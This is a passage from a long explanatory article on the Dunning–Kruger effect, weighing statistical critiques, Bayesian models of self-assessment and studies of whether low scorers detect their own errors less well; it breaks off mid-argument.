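A member of the team wrote in Social Science Space that nearly 80% of unskilled students judged their ability fairly well and 3.9% significantly underestimated it. That leaves roughly 16% who significantly overestimated it, about four times as many as underestimated it. Regression would produce such an imbalance among low scorers, so the imbalance doesn't support the dual-burden account. But the figures show that a group's average error can be large even when many of its members are nearly right.

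Magnus and Peresetsky instead attribute the pattern to the limits of the scale. Someone who scores 97 out of 100 can overestimate by at most 3 points but can underestimate by many more, and the reverse holds near zero. They tested the idea on 665 economics students in Moscow, who predicted their grade halfway through a statistics exam and earned a bonus mark if they came within 3 points. In the model, each student's prediction is her true grade plus a random error, but it can't go below 0 or above 100. They report that an extended version of the model fits the data almost perfectly and conclude that the Dunning–Kruger effect is a statistical artefact.

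Magnus and Peresetsky's evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion. They first estimated the typical random error at 12.5 marks. With errors of that size, a student who scored 10 would predict about 11.5 on average, and one who scored 40 would predict almost exactly 40. The limits of the scale barely affect students in the middle, and the average grade was about 40. To get the near-perfect fit, they had to set the random error at 29.6 marks, but the gaps between the students' real predictions and grades had a standard deviation of only 13. The limits of a scale can distort results near its ends, especially with percentile ranks, but they don't explain most of the pattern here.

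### The claim that the effect is only autocorrelation

The most widely shared version of the statistical critique is probably Blair Fix's *The Dunning-Kruger Effect is Autocorrelation*. Fix calls a person's test score x and their self-rating y. In the famous chart, readers see how the gap between the two, y − x, changes as x rises. Because x is part of both quantities, they will be correlated even if y is unrelated to x. Fix generated random scores and self-ratings for 1,000 imaginary people, drew the chart, and got a larger effect than Dunning and Kruger did in 1999. He concluded that the effect has nothing to do with human psychology.

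Fix is right about the arithmetic. If scores and self-ratings have the same spread and are unrelated, errors will correlate −.71 with scores. If the ratings correlate .3 with scores, the correlation between errors and scores is still −.59. So a strong link between low scores and overestimation is not evidence that low scorers have a special defect. Fix is also right that the chart's line for actual percentiles carries no information, because when people are sorted into quarters by score, the quarters must average close to the 12th, 37th, 62nd and 87th percentiles on any test.

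His mistake is to treat random numbers as a picture of people without the effect. People whose self-ratings are unrelated to their scores have no idea how well they did, and the low scorers among them really do overestimate themselves. The first reader to comment on the post made this objection, adding that in data without the effect people would know how good they were. Subtracting x doesn't create the pattern by itself either. If each of Ana's classmates guessed her true score plus or minus a couple of random marks, the errors would be those random marks and would have no relation to the scores. The pattern appears when self-ratings rise by less than scores do, and whether they do is a fact about people. ("Autocorrelation" is also an odd name for the problem, since statisticians normally use the word for a series that correlates with its own earlier values.)

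A writer for McGill University makes a similar mistake in arguing that a psychological effect can't be real if random noise reproduces it. The writer's example is a tendency to call heads more often than a computer that picks at random. Randomness is a sensible baseline for coin tosses because nobody can know how a coin will land. But we might expect people who have just taken a test to know something about how it went, so it would be an important discovery if their self-ratings were no better than noise.

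Random data do show that the chart can't establish Kruger and Dunning's explanation, because the chart would look much the same whether or not low scorers had less insight than high scorers. *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Explained* is more careful than Fix. It accepts that the errors are real and denies only that they show a difference in insight.

### Exams, debates and payments for accuracy

Kruger and Dunning replied to Krueger and Mueller in the same journal in 2002. They agreed that unreliable tests exaggerate errors in self-assessment but argued that unreliability "cannot fully explain this miscalibration". Ehrlinger and colleagues later tested this outside the laboratory by asking 124 psychology students to estimate their score out of 40 as they finished a course exam. The bottom quarter averaged 22.2 but estimated 30.4 on average.

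The same students took a second exam five weeks later, and their scores on the two correlated at .50. Ehrlinger and colleagues used this figure as the exam's reliability to estimate what a perfectly reliable exam would have shown. They divided the slope of the line relating estimates to scores by the reliability, which doubled the slope. The bottom quarter's overestimate fell only from 8.4 marks to 7.2, while the top quarter's underestimate almost disappeared, falling from 1.7 to 0.2. In percentile terms, the bottom quarter's error fell from 49 points to about 44.

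The correction does so little for the bottom quarter because the students' estimates hardly followed their scores. The top quarter scored 12.6 marks more than the bottom quarter but estimated only 2.5 more, a slope of about 0.2. Doubling that gives 0.4, still far below the slope of 1 that accurate estimates would have. The class as a whole also overestimated by 3.5 marks. These figures can be used to roughly divide up each group's error.

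| Part of the error (marks out of 40) | Bottom quarter | Top quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimation by the whole class | +3.5 | +3.5 |
| Unreliability of the exam | +1.2 | −1.5 |
| Weak link between estimates and scores, after correction | +3.7 | −3.7 |
| Total | +8.4 | −1.7 |

Ehrlinger and colleagues showed that unreliable testing accounts for little of the low scorers' error, and concluded that the pattern could not be a mere statistical artefact. But the two larger parts of the error are a general upward bias and regression, the two causes Krueger and Mueller had named. *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Explained* argues that Dunning and his colleagues kept answering the minor argument, about unreliability, and never answered the major one, which is a fair criticism on these figures.

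The debating tournament mentioned earlier had a similar result. Teams debated six rounds without learning who had won, and after each round the debaters estimated the score the judge had given them. Scores nearly always fell between 22 and 27. The bottom quarter overestimated their scores by 2.0 points, or 1.9 after correction for unreliability. The top quarter judged their scores accurately but shared the general optimism about winning, thinking they had won 95% of their matches when they had won 77%.

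Dunning has since cited a study by Feld, Sauermann and de Grip (2017) that avoids double dipping. The study asked economics students to estimate their exam performance and sorted them by their grades in earlier courses. The pattern shrank somewhat but survived. McIntosh and Della Sala (2022), in *Overconfident defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect*, reply that regression predicts this result. Even if a researcher measures height and weight very precisely, the shortest people will still rank higher for weight than for height.

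Ehrlinger and colleagues also tried a smaller payment for accuracy than the unsuccessful $100 offer described earlier. At a trap and skeet shooting competition, 46 competitors, who had used firearms for an average of 34.5 years, took a ten-question test on gun knowledge and safety. Some could double their $5 fee if their average confidence came within 5% of their score. The offer did not make people's self-assessments more accurate, and the low scorers became, if anything, more overconfident, although the bottom group had only about eight people. In another experiment, with 42 students, those who expected a professor to interview them about their answers to a logic test judged their performance no more accurately than the rest.

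These experiments are evidence against vanity and carelessness as explanations of the upward bias, but not against regression, because neither money nor the prospect of an interview gives people information about their scores.

### Whether regression explains anything

Dunning's best reply to the critics may be from 2011, when he wrote that calling the pattern a regression effect is "merely relabeling it", because someone still has to explain why people's estimates follow their performance so weakly. Regression to the mean results from that weak relation, so it can't be the cause. In the exam study, a slope of 0.2 implies that low scorers will overestimate themselves more than high scorers do, but the slope itself still needs an explanation, as does the better-than-average effect.

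McIntosh and Della Sala accept much of this. In their view, the imperfect relation between ability and self-ratings "does not tell us why" it exists, and it doesn't imply that the poorest performers have a special lack of insight. The two sides disagree less than the word "artefact" suggests, since both hold that people know too little about their own performance. Kruger and Dunning hold that low scorers know less about theirs than high scorers do. In Krueger and Mueller's model, everyone has equally little insight, and low scorers overrate themselves more because their scores are lower. A difference in insight should show up in how widely individual self-ratings scatter at each level of skill, which Gignac and Zajenkowski later tested, or in how well people can tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

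Dunning has also offered evidence that doesn't depend on the chart. In a class of 95 medical students learning to resuscitate patients, 36 failed the test, and only three of those realised it before they watched a video of themselves. This doesn't settle the dispute, because a class in which everyone expected to pass would produce nearly the same result even if the weak students had as much insight as the rest. After the video, 17 of the 36 recognised that they had failed. They had no further training in between, so at least 14 of them already knew enough to recognise a failed resuscitation once they could see it.

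## The view that overrating oneself can be a reasonable inference

Regression to the mean follows from a weak link between self-ratings and scores, but it doesn't explain why the link is weak. One possible reason is that people who have just finished a test are unsure how they did. A student who has done well in most of her courses has some grounds for thinking she did well this time too. If she did badly, she will overestimate her score, even though she reasoned sensibly from what she knew.

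This view is called the Bayesian account of the Dunning–Kruger pattern, after Bayes' rule, a formula for revising beliefs in light of evidence. People start with a prior belief about their ability and combine it with evidence from the task, such as how many answers they felt sure of. Their estimate falls between the two. The weaker the evidence, the closer the estimate stays to the prior belief, so people with very different scores can give similar estimates. This offers a psychological explanation for why people's estimates follow their scores so loosely.

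### A worked example

An example simpler than the published models shows the arithmetic. Suppose every student in a class expects to get 60% of logic questions right, and believes this as firmly as if she had already answered ten and got six right. The class then takes a 20-question quiz. To revise her belief, each student adds the ten imagined questions to the twenty real ones. A student who got 5 right on the quiz now has 11 right out of 30, or 37%, which is equivalent to about 7.3 out of 20. A student who got 17 right has 23 out of 30, equivalent to about 15.3 out of 20.

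Those figures rest on the assumption that the students know which of their answers are right. But a student who knew that could count them and report a score of 5. The 7.3 is a sensible estimate of her ability, or of her score on another similar quiz. Her prior belief should affect her estimate of her score on the quiz she has just taken only to the extent that she is unsure about her answers.

Now suppose that each student misjudges 40% of her right answers and 40% of her wrong ones, and takes these judgments at face value. The student with 5 right answers recognises 3 of them but also counts 6 of her 15 wrong answers as right, so she thinks she got 9. Combined with her prior belief, that makes 15 out of 30, or an estimate of 10. The student with 17 right answers counts about 11.4 as right and arrives at an estimate of 11.6. Their scores differ by 12 marks, but their estimates differ by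 only 1.6. Most of the narrowing comes from the misjudged answers, which would produce estimates of 9 and 11.4 without the prior belief.

The weaker student overestimates her score by 5 marks and the stronger one underestimates hers by 5.4, even though they started with the same belief and misjudged the same share of their answers.

### The model of Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths

Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, worked this idea out in full. They began with the Rasch formula, which testing specialists use to estimate students' ability from their answers:

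P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Here θ is a person's ability and β is the difficulty of the question. When the two are equal, the chance of a right answer is 50%. It rises to 73% if ability is one unit above difficulty and falls to 27% if it is one unit below. The person in the model uses the formula backwards to estimate her ability from the answers she believes are right.

Because people can't always tell whether they are right, Jansen and her co-authors added an error parameter, ε, which is the chance that a person is wrong about whether a given answer is correct:

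P(believes she is right) = (1 − ε) × P(right) + ε × P(wrong)

With an ε of 0.4, someone whose ability is one unit above the difficulty of the questions will think her answer is right on 55% of them, and someone one unit below will think so on 45%. Feeling right is then weak evidence of ability. With an ε of 0.5, both will feel right half the time, so the feeling is no evidence of ability and each can rely only on her prior belief. Unlike the students in the simpler example, the person in this model gives her impressions less weight to allow for her own misjudgments. For multiple-choice tests, the model also includes the chance of a lucky guess.

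The prior belief about ability is a bell curve whose mean sets the height of the line relating estimated scores to true ones. In Jansen and colleagues' simulation of a ten-question test, setting the mean at 0.5 (a 62% chance of answering an average question correctly) increased overestimation at every score. Setting it at −0.5 (a 38% chance) made everyone except the lowest scorers underestimate themselves. The error parameter, ε, mainly affects the slope. As it rises, the line flattens and people's estimates become more alike, whatever they scored.

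The slope also depends on how firmly people hold their prior beliefs. A flat line could therefore mean that people can't tell which of their answers are right, or that they can tell but are slow to change their minds about themselves. Estimates of total scores can't easily separate these possibilities.

With the same ε for everyone and a mildly optimistic prior belief, the model reproduces the Dunning–Kruger pattern, including the larger errors at the bottom. To represent the dual-burden account, Jansen and her co-authors let ε fall as skill rises:

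ε = ε₀ − α × share correct

If ε₀ is 0.4 and α is 0.3, someone who gets everything wrong misjudges 40% of her answers, someone who gets half right misjudges 25%, and someone with a perfect score misjudges 10%.

| True score (of 20) | Estimate if nobody misjudges any answers | Estimate if everyone misjudges 40% | Estimate if misjudging falls with skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.3 | 10.0 | 9.5 |
| 11 | 11.3 | 10.8 | 11.0 |
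| 17 | 15.3 | 11.6 | 14.0 |

Low scorers overestimate themselves in all three cases. When everyone is equally good at judging answers, estimates rise by the same amount for each extra mark. When misjudging falls with skill, estimates rise by 1.5 between scores of 5 and 11 and by 3.0 between 11 and 17, so the line bends upwards. The usual chart has only one point for each quarter of the class, which is too few to show the bend reliably. Jansen and her co-authors therefore recruited thousands of people to look for it, and the version in which misjudging falls with skill fitted their data better.

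### Whether people really rely on their prior beliefs

An earlier experiment by Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2018), reported in *Modeling the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, tested the role of evidence more directly. In it, 93 people answered 20 logic questions from a law school admissions test, predicting their score beforehand and estimating it again afterwards. Half also learned after each question whether they had got it right, which should bring ε close to zero.

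| Correlation between | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction before the test and estimate after it | .67 | .03 |
| Estimate after the test and actual score | .44 | .89 |

People stayed close to their predictions when they had little evidence and abandoned them when they had good evidence, as they should under the Bayesian account. The .67 may also partly reflect people's wish to be consistent with the number they had just given.

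On average, these people underestimated themselves. Those without feedback scored 10.2 and guessed 8.8. Even those with feedback, who needed only to keep count, scored 9.6 and guessed 8.3. The model can fit these results if the prior belief is slightly pessimistic, but Jansen and her co-authors chose the prior that best matched the final estimates. An optimistic prior would have fitted an overconfident group just as easily, so it is hard to test whether prior beliefs explain the direction of people's errors unless researchers measure those beliefs separately.

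### Hard quizzes and other people's scores

Moore and Healy did measure them. Before each of the 18 trivia quizzes described earlier, the students predicted their own score and another participant's. The average prediction was 5.36 out of 10 for both, so the students did not start out expecting to do better than others.

In Moore and Healy's theory, people know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well. Suppose a student expects everyone to score about 5 on a quiz, but it is very hard. She gets 1 right and has the impression that she got about 1 right. Since that impression might be mistaken, she moves her estimate only three-quarters of the way towards it, to 2. She also takes it as evidence that the quiz was hard for everyone, but she may just have been unlucky or weak on the topic, so she lowers her estimate for other people by only half as much, to 3.5. If the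 others also averaged 1, she has overestimated her own score by 1 mark and placed herself 1.5 marks below people who did no better.

On an easy quiz, both errors reverse. If everyone scores 9, the same reasoning leads her to estimate 8 for herself and 6.5 for others. So the theory predicts that people will overestimate their scores on hard tasks but place themselves below others, and do the opposite on easy ones. All of this happened in the experiment. In the theory, "hard" and "easy" mean harder or easier than people expected. That may be why people underestimated their scores on the difficult law school questions, if they expected them to be difficult.

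The students also revised their beliefs roughly as the theory requires. After taking a quiz, they changed their estimates by an average of 3.4 marks for themselves and 2.6 for the other participant. But prior beliefs had little influence on their estimates of their own scores. Each extra mark a student scored raised the estimate by 0.86, whereas each extra mark predicted beforehand raised it by only 0.08. For estimates of the other participant, the figures were 0.31 and 0.28. People usually know whether they know the capital of a country, so they have little need to rely on a general opinion of themselves. In the logic and grammar tests of 1999, estimates followed scores much more loosely, so prior beliefs could have influenced them more.

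Less certain students should also be more influenced by what they expected. On the hard quizzes, students who gave wider ranges for their scores overestimated more (a correlation of .47), and on the easy quizzes they underestimated more (.45). This is weaker support than it appears, because Moore and Healy calculated each estimate by averaging over all the scores a student thought possible. When the true score is close to zero, a wider spread of guesses raises that average, whatever the student expected beforehand.

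The theory may also help explain the Dunning–Kruger pattern. *Confidence biases and learning among intuitive Bayesians* (2017) points out that a task that is hard for a weak performer may be easy for a strong one. If people overestimate themselves on tasks they find hard, the weakest performers on any task should overestimate themselves the most. The paper found this pattern at the middle and high levels of a task that became harder as people progressed. However, the University of Bath's *New research turns the Dunning-Kruger effect on its head* reports an analysis in which the most able people were the most overconfident, after the researchers allowed for luck.

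### Juggling, chess and driving abroad

People's ratings of their everyday skills depend on difficulty in the same way. In *Lake Wobegon be gone!* (1999), Justin Kruger asked 37 Cornell students to compare themselves with their classmates and reported a below-average effect, the tendency of most people to rank themselves below their peers at difficult things. Korbmacher, Kwan and Feldman repeated the study with 240 American online workers in *Both better and worse than others depending on difficulty* (2022).

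| Skill | Average claimed percentile, 1999 | Average claimed percentile, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 65.4 | 65.2 |
| Riding a bicycle | 64.0 | 61.0 |
| Using a computer mouse | 58.8 | 71.2 |
| Telling jokes | 46.5 | 52.4 |
| Playing chess | 27.8 | 41.0 |
| Juggling | 26.5 | 32.0 |
| Computer programming | 24.8 | 40.7 |

Kruger's explanation is that people think mainly about their own skill and forget about other people's. Someone who can't juggle ranks herself low, although most of her classmates can't juggle either. In the replication, people's ratings of their own skill predicted the rank they claimed much better than their ratings of other people's skill did. In Moore and Healy's theory, people do consider others but know too little about them. Their students placed themselves too low on hard quizzes even though they also estimated another person's score separately, so they can hardly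 have forgotten that person. Both explanations may be right. Neither requires a general wish to feel superior, which would not lead people to put themselves at the 27th percentile.

Korbmacher and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the skills. People asked about driving an automatic car in their own country put themselves at the 66th percentile on average. Others, asked about driving a manual car in a foreign country where traffic keeps to the opposite side of the road, put themselves at the 41st. People thus rated themselves below average at a familiar skill when the circumstances were strange enough. Difficulty didn't always have this effect, since people asked about saving 20% of their income every month still put themselves near the 63rd percentile.

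These results count against any general claim that people overrate themselves in unfamiliar domains. But neither study asked participants to juggle, and someone who ranks herself at the 27th percentile might still wrongly believe that she could keep three balls in the air for half a minute. Overplacement is more likely when a new skill *seems* easy, because beginners will think they are doing well and won't realise that everyone else finds it easy too.

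### What "rational" means here

Jansen and her co-authors call a self-assessment rational if it follows from a person's beliefs and evidence, whether or not those beliefs were well founded. By this standard, a student who is convinced for no good reason that she is brilliant at logic can revise her opinion rationally after a poor test and still greatly overrate herself. The Bayesian account explains why her opinion changed so little, but not how she came to hold it.

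This matters most for new skills, because beginners have no track record and have to rely on a prior belief from elsewhere. A good essay writer may expect to be good at logic. That is reasonable only if the two abilities tend to go together, and she may have no way of knowing whether they do. Clearer Thinking has argued that estimates too close to the average can be rational when people have little evidence about their skill. Such estimates are harder to defend when people have plenty of evidence.

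Moore and Healy make a weaker claim, because they do not think people are perfect Bayesians. Their predictions assume only that people's estimates fall somewhere between what they expected and what they observed. Their theory also cannot explain why the students were too certain of their estimates at every level of difficulty.

Economists have applied a stricter standard, under which people's prior beliefs must match the real distribution of ability. *Apparent Overconfidence* (Benoît and Dubra, 2011) showed that most people can rate themselves above average even then. *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?* (Benoît, Dubra and Moore, 2013) gives an example with equal numbers of bad, middling and excellent drivers, whose chances of an accident in a given period are 80%, 40% and zero. At first, nobody knows which kind of driver they are. After one period, 60%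 of them have had no accident. By Bayes' rule, each of these drivers has a 5 in 9 chance of being excellent, so each can reasonably claim to be better than average. The 40% who had accidents have become correspondingly pessimistic, so no driver has made a mistake. The accident-free drivers' beliefs also fit the real distribution, since 5 in 9 of 60% is the third of all drivers who are excellent.

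The same reasoning also limits how much apparent overconfidence can be rational. At most 60% of people can correctly believe that they have at least an even chance of being in the top 30%, because if more did, over 30% would have to end up there. In a well-known 1981 survey, 82.5% of American drivers put themselves in the top 30%, which is too many to be rational if they meant that they had at least an even chance of belonging there.

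Benoît and colleagues then tested whether people exceed these limits when money is at stake. In one experiment, 129 people could win $10 either through a random draw with a 50% chance or by scoring in the top 30% on an easy quiz. About 52% bet on their own score, which is within the limit. If they had bet rationally, at least half of them should have reached the top 30%, but only 33% did. In another experiment, 74 students estimated their chance of finishing in the top half. In a rational population these estimates should average about 50%, but they averaged 67%.

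The students in the second experiment first took a five-question practice quiz. Those who got all five right gave themselves a 71% chance of finishing in the top half, and 71% of them did. Those who got three or four right gave themselves nearly the same chance, but only about 40% of them finished in the top half. This fits the Dunning–Kruger pattern, and Benoît and colleagues describe these students as relatively unskilled and unaware of it.

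On a more charitable reading, based on Moore and Healy's theory, people who find a quiz easier than expected may reasonably conclude that they did better than others. They can therefore exceed the limits on one easy quiz without being overconfident across quizzes in general. However, half of the participants in the first experiment had seen a chart of how other people scored on the same test, and this made no difference to how they bet. Some may have preferred betting on themselves to betting on a draw. In the second experiment, students also had little financial reason to report their chances honestly, because a student who overstated her chances by 30 percentage points would lose less than 54 cents on average.

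## Do low scorers detect their own errors less well?

All the accounts so far predict that low scorers will overestimate themselves the most, so finding that pattern again can't show which account is right. The accounts differ on whether low scorers are also worse at detecting their own errors, and whether this is why they overestimate themselves. The table shows the Bayesian account in its simplest form, in which everyone misjudges the same share of their answers.

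| Account | Line relating estimates to scores | Error detection | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-burden | Bends: flatter among low scorers, steeper among high scorers | Worse in low scorers, which makes them overestimate | Learning the skill shows people how badly they did |
| Statistical by-product | Straight | Any difference plays no part in the pattern | Gives no reason for people to re-rate a test they have already taken |
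| Bayesian | Straight | Equally good at every level of skill | Good evidence corrects estimates, even if people learn nothing about the skill |

Training experiments are the weakest evidence on whether low scorers detect their own errors less well. The 1999 logic lesson made low scorers' estimates of their performance more realistic, but in the 2018 experiment by Jansen and colleagues, just telling people which answers were right also made their estimates follow their scores closely. The shape of the line relating estimates to scores and direct measurements of error detection have been more informative.

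### A bend in the line

To look for the bend, Jansen and colleagues repeated the 1999 grammar and logic studies with thousands of American online workers. Each test had 20 questions with five options, and Kruger and Dunning supplied the closest versions they could to the originals. Jansen's team excluded anyone who twice failed a check on the instructions, so that careless people wouldn't be mistaken for unskilled ones.

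| Test | People | Average score (of 20) | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 3,515 | 10.17 | 12.49 |
| Logic | 3,543 | 9.45 | 10.86 |

On both the grammar and logic tests, a model in which more skilled people misjudged their answers less often fitted the data better than one in which everyone misjudged equally often. A model with an extra parameter always fits at least as well, so Jansen and her co-authors tested whether the improvement was larger than chance would produce. The χ² statistic was 36.95 for grammar and 56.91 for logic, both above the threshold of 3.84.

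With samples this large, however, even a slight bend can pass such a test. The fitted models show how slight it was.

| Test | Answers misjudged, if equal for everyone | Answers misjudged at a score of 0, if it falls with skill | Answers misjudged at a score of 20 | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 40% | 45% | 35% | 1.0% |
| Logic | 45% | 50% | 35% | 1.6% |

Adding the bend to the model reduced the typical gap between its prediction and a person's estimate only from 3.76 to 3.74 marks in grammar and from 3.97 to 3.94 in logic. But scores explain little of the variation in people's estimates, about 8% in grammar and 4% in logic without the bend, and about 9% and 5.5% with it. The bend's effect is tiny compared with the differences between people who got the same score, but less so compared with everything that scores explain.

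The percentages of misjudged answers shouldn't be taken literally. A misjudging rate of 35% would mean that someone with a perfect score thought 7 of her 20 answers were wrong. Jansen and her co-authors inferred these rates from people's estimates of their total scores and never asked about individual answers. So the bend, like the slope, can't show whether low scorers miss their errors or notice them but are slow to change their minds about themselves.

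In *Rethinking the Dunning-Kruger effect*, Gignac (2024) examined where such a bend matters by comparing a straight line with a flexible curve that follows the data more closely. He used two samples of about 3,500 people who had taken tests of grammar and logical reasoning. The bend added at most 7 to 9 percentile points of overestimation, and only for about 0.2% of people (roughly seven per sample), all of whom scored at chance level. People who guess every answer can't know which guesses were right, so a flat stretch at the very bottom is poor evidence of a special deficit. Still, this comparison probably understates the bend, because fitting a straight line to bent data pulls the line toward the bend.

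### Self-rated intelligence

Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, looked for the bend in how people rate their intelligence. They had 929 people compare their intelligence with other people's on a 25-point scale and then solve a set of visual puzzles. The line relating self-ratings to puzzle scores was essentially straight, and less able people's self-ratings scattered no more widely around it than other people's. The correlation between ability and distance from the line was only −.05.

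In *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski* (2023), Hiller objected to the scale used for self-ratings, because a relationship can look straight on one scale and curved on another. Gignac and Zajenkowski had converted the scale's 25 points into IQs from 40 to 160 in equal steps, so someone who marked 20 received a self-rated IQ of 135, which only about 1% of people exceed. Hiller thought such a person more likely meant to claim a place near the 80th percentile, an IQ of about 112. Gignac and Zajenkowski reanalysed their data on Hiller's scale in *Still no Dunning-Kruger effect* (2023) and again found no support for the dual-burden account, so their choice of scale doesn't explain the result.

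Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure (2025), in *Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, found that self-ratings rose less steeply with ability among low scorers than among high scorers. They used data on 4,429 people from a study of children born in Britain in one week of 1970. They combined 18 tests taken at ages 5, 10 and 16 into one measure of ability, and seven questions, such as whether the child was good at mathematics, into one self-rating. An extra standard deviation of ability raised self-ratings by about 0.25 standard deviations at the average ability of the bottom quarter, and by about 0.86 at the average of the top quarter. Girls rated themselves about 0.3 standard deviations lower than equally able boys, but the difference in steepness was similar for both.

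Allowing for the bend raised the share of variation explained from 25.0% to 27.6%, a relative improvement of about 10%. When Adamecz and colleagues used percentiles instead, the improvement was only about 2%. Hiller's point about scales therefore matters here, even though it didn't establish a bend in Gignac and Zajenkowski's data. An American study that Adamecz and colleagues cite found an improvement of 1.1%.

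These studies provide only indirect evidence about error detection. Gignac and Zajenkowski's participants rated themselves before they had answered any questions, and the British children could draw on years of school marks. Able children may judge their own ability more accurately because their teachers keep telling them they are able, rather than because they are good at noticing mistakes.

### Confidence in each answer

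McIntosh and his colleagues measured error detection directly by asking people to judge every attempt. *Wise Up* (McIntosh, Fowler and colleagues, 2019) first did this with the pointing and memory tasks mentioned earlier. In McIntosh and colleagues' 2022 experiment, 151 students and graduates solved 48 visual puzzles, which served only to measure their skill, then solved 90 more and rated their confidence from 1 to 4 after each. Using separate puzzles avoids measuring skill and error detection from the same answers.

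Each puzzle offered two answers, which we can call A and B. The researchers measured performance with d′ ("d-prime"), which shows how well someone tells two things apart:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is how often a person chooses A when A is right, and F is how often they choose A when B is right. The function z converts each share into standard deviations on a bell curve, and d′ is z(H) − z(F). For someone who guesses, H and F are equal, so d′ is 0. For someone who gets 84% of both kinds of puzzle right, H is 84% and F is 16%, so d′ is about 1 − (−1) = 2.

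Meta-d′ measures error detection. It is the d′ a person would need to produce her confidence ratings if she made perfect use of what she knew. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives her efficiency. Suppose one solver has a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1.6, while another has a d′ of 1 and a meta-d′ of 0.8. The weaker solver is worse at telling her right answers from her wrong ones, but both have an efficiency of 80%.

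| Measure | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|
| Error detection (meta-d′) | .66 |
| Efficiency (meta-d′ / d′) | −.13, not reliably different from zero |
| Confidence, giving right and wrong answers equal weight | .30 |

Low scorers detected their errors less well, but about as well as their limited knowledge of the puzzles allowed. Fleming and Lau point out in *How to measure metacognition* that the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones rises with performance, so a fair comparison between strong and weak performers has to account for that.

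McIntosh and his co-authors then tested whether poor error detection caused the overestimation. They used path analysis, which divides the link between two measures into routes that pass through other measures. Skill had a total effect of −.54 on how much people overrated their rank. The route through performance contributed −.68, and the routes through error detection and general confidence contributed +.14, which weakened the Dunning–Kruger pattern. Among people who performed equally well, those who were worse at detecting errors gave themselves slightly *lower* ranks. Similarly, less skilled people in the 2019 study had less insight, but this did not contribute significantly to their overestimation.

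McIntosh and his co-authors conclude that they have refuted the dual-burden account. Their evidence is stronger for estimates of rank than for estimates of score. For score estimates, no single route was significant in the full model. Performance emerged as the main cause only after the researchers dropped two of the other routes, as they had planned in advance.

The analysis also assumes that poor error detection pushes everyone's estimates in the same direction, whereas in Jansen and colleagues' model it raises low scorers' estimates and lowers high scorers'. Most people in the 2022 experiment did well, with an average score of 77.5 on a scale where guessing earns 0 and a perfect performance 100. Poor error detection would therefore have lowered most people's estimates, and a path analysis could easily miss that it raised a few people's. The experiment is good evidence that low scorers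 use their knowledge as well as other people do, but weaker evidence that their poorer error detection adds nothing to their overestimation.

### Less confident than others, but perhaps not unconfident enough

The newest direct test used knowledge questions rather than puzzles. In *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy*, McIntosh, Claydon and colleagues (2026) gave 537 British adults 30 true-or-false statements about viruses and probability, such as "antibiotics can kill viruses". After each answer, people rated their confidence on a four-point scale from "not at all confident" to "very confident".

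People who knew more were clearly more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. This difference was smaller among people who knew little, who were also less confident overall. With right and wrong answers weighted equally, average confidence on the four-point scale rose from about 2.0 for the lowest scorers to 2.7 for the highest. People who were more sceptical about Covid and its vaccines knew somewhat less and were slightly less confident, contrary to the popular idea that they are ignorant and sure of themselves.

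These results are strong evidence against the stereotype of the ignorant person who is sure of being right. But someone can be less confident than others and still too confident. In the 2022 experiment, the weakest solvers got only about half the puzzles right, barely better than chance, yet their average confidence was about 2.3 out of 4. McIntosh and his co-authors consider this appropriate because the best solvers gave similar ratings to their own wrong answers. However, a strong solver who feels unsure may still get many such puzzles right. Because the ratings weren't percentages, we can't use them to tell whether both groups' confidence was equally justified.

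People may also doubt their individual answers and still rate themselves generously overall. McIntosh and colleagues describe a study in which 2,043 hospital visitors took a Covid quiz. The bottom quarter averaged about 35% and the top quarter about 55%, but people at every level rated their knowledge close to 7 out of 10. Yet the lowest scorers were much less certain of their individual answers. Rating one's knowledge at 7 out of 10 isn't the same as claiming to have got 70% of the questions right, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

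Overall self-ratings aren't always inflated. PsyPost's *Study finds little evidence of the Dunning-Kruger effect in political knowledge* describes research by Hall and Smith in which students rating their general knowledge of politics recognised that they weren't experts. Hall and Smith suggest that people are humbler about a broad subject than about a test they have just taken.

### Why the results differ

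Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. Someone who runs out of time on a visual puzzle knows she hasn't solved it, but someone who follows a mistaken grammar rule gets an answer that seems right. McIntosh and his co-authors accept that people who follow a wrong rule can be confidently mistaken, but treat this as a special case. It may be more common than that suggests, since wrong rules are common in grammar and logic, the two subjects in which Jansen and her co-authors found the bend.

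The cognitive reflection test consists of questions that invite a wrong answer. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, although it costs 5. *Dunning–Kruger effects in reasoning*, by Pennycook, Ross and colleagues, reports that the people who made the most errors on this test overestimated their performance. Another study of the test, *Dunning-Kruger Effect*, links overconfidence to these intuitive errors in particular. Unlike having no idea, thinking of a tempting wrong answer gives people no reason to doubt themselves.

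Sample size matters because the competing models differ most at the extremes, where there are few people. In a bell curve, about 21 of 929 people fall more than two standard deviations below the average, compared with about 80 of 3,500. Jansen and her co-authors estimated from pilot data that even 4,000 people would give them only an 80% chance, or slightly better, of detecting the bend. With 929 people, Gignac and Zajenkowski could have missed a slight bend. But they would probably have detected one as strong as the bend in grammar, so sample size is unlikely to fully explain why they didn't find one.

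Another difference between the studies is that Jansen and her co-authors analysed people's estimates of their own scores, while Gignac and Zajenkowski asked people to compare themselves with others. Mistaken beliefs about other people's ability could hide a slight bend in such comparisons. The 2022 experiment collected both kinds of estimate, but its evidence against the dual-burden account was weakest for people's estimates of their own scores, where Jansen and her co-authors found the bend.

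On balance, the evidence suggests that uncertainty and prior beliefs common to everyone produce most of the Dunning–Kruger pattern, and that poorer error detection among low scorers adds a modest amount in some tasks. Jansen and colleagues' figures roughly indicate how much. Suppose a student gets 5 of 20 questions right and estimates her score by counting the answers she believes are right, without relying on any prior belief.

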